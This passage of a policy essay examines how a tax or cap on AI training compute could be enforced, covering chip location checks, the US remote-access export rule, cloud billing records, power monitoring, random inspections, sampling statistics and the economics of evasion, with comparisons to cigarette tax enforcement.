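The industry disagrees about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation.

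### How a location check works

The bill's strictest option uses signal travel time to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

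A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the network may be busy or the owner may have added delay. The owner cannot remove the delay that distance causes, so the check can confirm that a chip is near the server but not that it is somewhere else. The check also works only if the chip's secret key stays in the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key could use a cheap computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

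Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that locates chips using server readings and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the United States. The tool covered just over 100,000 chips at the time. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s a year earlier, so the tool probably still doesn't cover most of the world's AI chips.

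Even perfect location checks would not show that a chip had used a token. A chip could answer every signal from the right building while its owner trained a model on it without paying. Location checks would help a token scheme mainly by showing inspectors which building to visit.

### Chips abroad and divided runs

A developer that can't smuggle chips into its own country can rent them in another. The United States tried to restrict this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around export restrictions.

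Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule applies to American chips wherever they go, including after a resale or a change of use. Data centres already providing such computing have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

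A token law could copy this approach and charge for computing on any chip that contains American technology, wherever the chip is. New York has no such power over cigarettes from Georgia. But other governments might object to an American tax on computing in their territory, and American inspectors would need their permission to check it.

The rule counts computing as significant above a total score of 12 million. An H100 scores about 16,000, which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the 16 bits in each number. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s. With that many chips, the 145-day run would take about 53 years. But a developer could rent 750 chips from each of 134 unrelated companies and have slightly more than the original 100,000.

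To discourage splitting, the rule adds up computing across "linked" data centres, meaning those networked to work as a unified whole. The 134 sites would have to exchange results constantly to train one model, which might make them linked. It is less clear how each company would know about the other 133. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how the rule adds up computing.

### Registers, bills, power and visits

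Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt dangerous training runs. It combines limits built into chips with export and production controls and a way to trace chips and their users. They compare it to income tax. Permission before a run is like an employer withholding tax from wages, and inspections afterwards are like an audit. A token scheme would need both, because requiring a token before a run does not catch runs that never used one, just as withholding misses wages paid in cash.

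The proposed global register would track chips from one owner to the next, and would work best if it started at the factory. If chip makers' books show a million chips sold and owners have registered 960,000, the issuer knows that 40,000 are missing, even if it doesn't know where they are. No tobacco inspector has a comparable figure for cigarettes from secret factories. The issuer would also lack this figure for chips from makers that refused to take part, perhaps in China.

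To bill customers, cloud companies already record how many chips each one uses and for how long. Ansari rates these records as usable now, but they do not cover chips that a developer owns or show what the same customer rents elsewhere. One remedy would be to make cloud companies identify their customers, as banks do, and report anyone whose chip-hours approach a threshold, though a customer using several names could still stay below it.

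Software can also look for training runs disguised as other work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training across ten types of model with 95% accuracy, from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to hide their training.

Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 large jobs whose owners say they are not AI training, but 100 of them are. If the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it flags 95 of the training runs and 495 of the other jobs. Only 16% of the flagged jobs are training runs. An inspector could still use the list, because checking 590 jobs is much easier than checking 10,000, but nobody should be fined based on the list alone.

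Electricity use is harder to hide, since a cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 140 megawatts and infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre. But climate simulations and other scientific work also use a lot of power, and Ansari found no published figures on how often power monitoring mistakes them for AI training. Small runs barely show up. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, or roughly a thousandth of the large cluster's draw.

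A visit can settle many of these doubts if the inspector sees the real machines. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions relabelled goods and an inspection involving 2,107 servers. Huang told senators that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a large customer in Singapore, in June 2025 after inspections of Megaspeed's data centres. He said Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's staff examine some of the boxes.

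An inspector who chooses which servers to open does not need to open many. If a tenth of 2,107 servers were fakes, opening 30 at random would reveal at least one about 96% of the time. The inspector should also make each chip sign a fresh random number, since an empty case with the right label cannot produce the signature.

### What 300 checks can find

The same arithmetic works for a whole country. Suppose 1% of registered chips are running without tokens. A single random check has a 99% chance of missing them, so 300 checks have a 0.99<sup>300</sup> chance of missing them every time, which is about 5%, and about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the number of chips, so 300 would work almost as well for ten million chips as for one million.

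Rarer cheating takes more checks to detect. If only 0.1% of chips were running without tokens, inspectors would have a 26% chance of finding one in 300 checks, and would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance.

The checks also have to be properly random, which is expensive when the chips are in many places. Suppose a million chips are spread evenly over 100 data centres, and all 10,000 cheating chips are in one of them. If inspectors save on travel by checking 30 chips at each of ten data centres, they have only a 10% chance of visiting that one. Checking three chips at every data centre also takes 300 checks, but it is certain to find the cheating, because every chip at that data centre is running without tokens.

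These methods cannot detect chips that are not on the register. Suppose the million registered chips are all compliant and smugglers have brought in another 100,000. The inspectors make their 300 checks, find no violations and conclude with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of chips are noncompliant. In fact 9% are (100,000 out of 1.1 million). Making 3,000 checks, or checking the whole register, would only make the inspectors more confident in the wrong conclusion.

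### A litter survey for computing

New York's litter surveys avoided this problem because the researchers didn't need a list of sellers. To do the same, a token issuer would need a trace that computing leaves even when nobody has declared it.

An auditor could choose finished AI models at random from those on sale or free to download, estimate how much computing each one took, and ask the developer for matching tokens. If a model needed about 500,000 tokens and the developer could show only 100,000, estimation error would be unlikely to explain the gap, because the two usual methods differ by a factor of only about 1.4. A developer that had used 450,000 tokens would probably escape detection. The survey would also miss any model that its owner kept secret, as surveys of littered cigarette packs miss people who smoke at home.

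Broken chips would be the closest equivalent of litter. An issuer could check the serial numbers of chips that turn up in repair shops and scrapyards, and count how many are missing from the register. This sample would overrepresent old and badly cooled chips. Smugglers might also scratch off the serial numbers, but a chip without one would itself be suspicious.

Trade records already provide a sample of this kind, because the buyer's country may have no reason to hide trade that the seller's country forbids. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Some of the $3.2 billion difference may be innocent, since countries often disagree about where a shipment came from when it passes through a third port.

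*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace restricted chips to Chinese users, including universities. These sources are useful because the people who created them weren't thinking about American inspectors, but the Chinese government could stop publishing its records.

With two separate lists of large AI data centres, an issuer could estimate how many sites both had missed. Biologists use this method to count fish. Suppose a survey of power use finds 60 sites, trade records point to 50, and 30 are on both lists. The power survey found 30 of the 50 sites in the trade records, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all sites, there are about 100 in total. The two lists contain 80 different sites, so about 20 are on neither.

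The method assumes that appearing on one list makes a site no more likely to appear on the other. That is doubtful here, because an owner who hides a site's power supply will probably hide its shipments too. The true number of missing sites would then be more than 20. Even an estimate that is too low would be more useful than a register that shows no missing sites.

### When evasion pays

For someone who cares only about money, evasion pays when the charge saved is greater than the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty (including the unpaid charge).

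A New York shop that sells 10,000 packs a year with forged stamps saves $6.85 on each, or $68,500. If its chance of being caught is 10%, the fine would have to be more than $685,000 to deter it. But if the business is worth $100,000, the owner cannot pay more than that. The state would then have to raise the chance of detection above 68.5%, or threaten something other than a fine, such as prison.

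A developer that evades the 1% levy on its $700 million training run saves $7 million. At the same 10% chance of detection, a penalty of just over $70 million would be enough to deter it, and a company that can afford the run can probably afford the fine. The developer is also likely to face a much higher chance of being caught. Its 100,000 chips occupy a few very large buildings and many employees know what the chips are doing, whereas a shop can hide forged packs under the counter.

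| Who evades | Amount gained | Penalty needed at a 10% chance of detection | Penalty needed at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shop, 10,000 packs | $68,500 | $685,000 | About $76,000 |
| Developer evading a levy | $7 million | $70 million | About $7.8 million |
| Developer evading a cap | $1 billion | $10 billion | About $1.1 billion |

A cap is much harder to enforce with fines, because the forbidden model could be worth $1 billion more than it cost. Confiscating the model would help, since a developer caught in time would lose the profit and the $700 million it spent. But at a 10% chance of detection, the government would still need to add a fine of about $8.3 billion. For a cap, raising the chance of detection would probably achieve more than raising the fine.

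The smuggling cases suggest that fines may also be hard to collect. The company that breaks the law may be a shell with no assets, set up to buy one shipment, while the company that uses the chips is in a country where an American court can't enforce a fine. A frontier developer that bought its computing through such a shell would be as hard to fine as the corner shop. The government could instead ask for a deposit on every chip and return it when the owner showed that the chip was still in place or had been scrapped. New York's stamping agents post security for a similar reason.

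### Whether AI is easier to watch than tobacco

Untokened computation should be easier to find than untaxed cigarettes in several ways. A carton of cigarettes fits in a shopping bag and smoking them destroys the evidence, whereas a large training run needs months of electricity on the scale of a small city's. Anyone in a warm climate can grow tobacco, but very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Those companies depend on specialised machines from suppliers such as ASML in the Netherlands, and another of the bills before Congress would restrict these machines further. Ansari lists these advantages too, and adds that outsiders can measure computing, unlike data or algorithms.

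Smugglers seem to have moved billions of dollars' worth of servers through ordinary ports, even though servers are bulky, expensive and carry serial numbers. Ansari also found that the American, European and British governments had all relied on developers' own figures for computing and had no independent technical means of checking them. Part of the problem may be that nobody looked very hard until recently, and more inspectors could fix that.

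Cross-border access is a more lasting problem, because a customer can move a training run to another country without moving any chips. Better methods for training across distant sites would let developers replace one conspicuous building with many ordinary ones. Ansari warns that software that detects AI training becomes less accurate when the training is spread among several providers.

Inspections that depend on size would all become less effective if training needed less computing. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect developers' efficiency gains to make any fixed threshold outdated, and they suggest that experts lower it regularly. But a lower threshold means more sites to watch. If the computing needed for a given model halved every year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take 6,250 after four years. Those chips would draw less than 9 megawatts, about what an ordinary corporate data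 centre might use.
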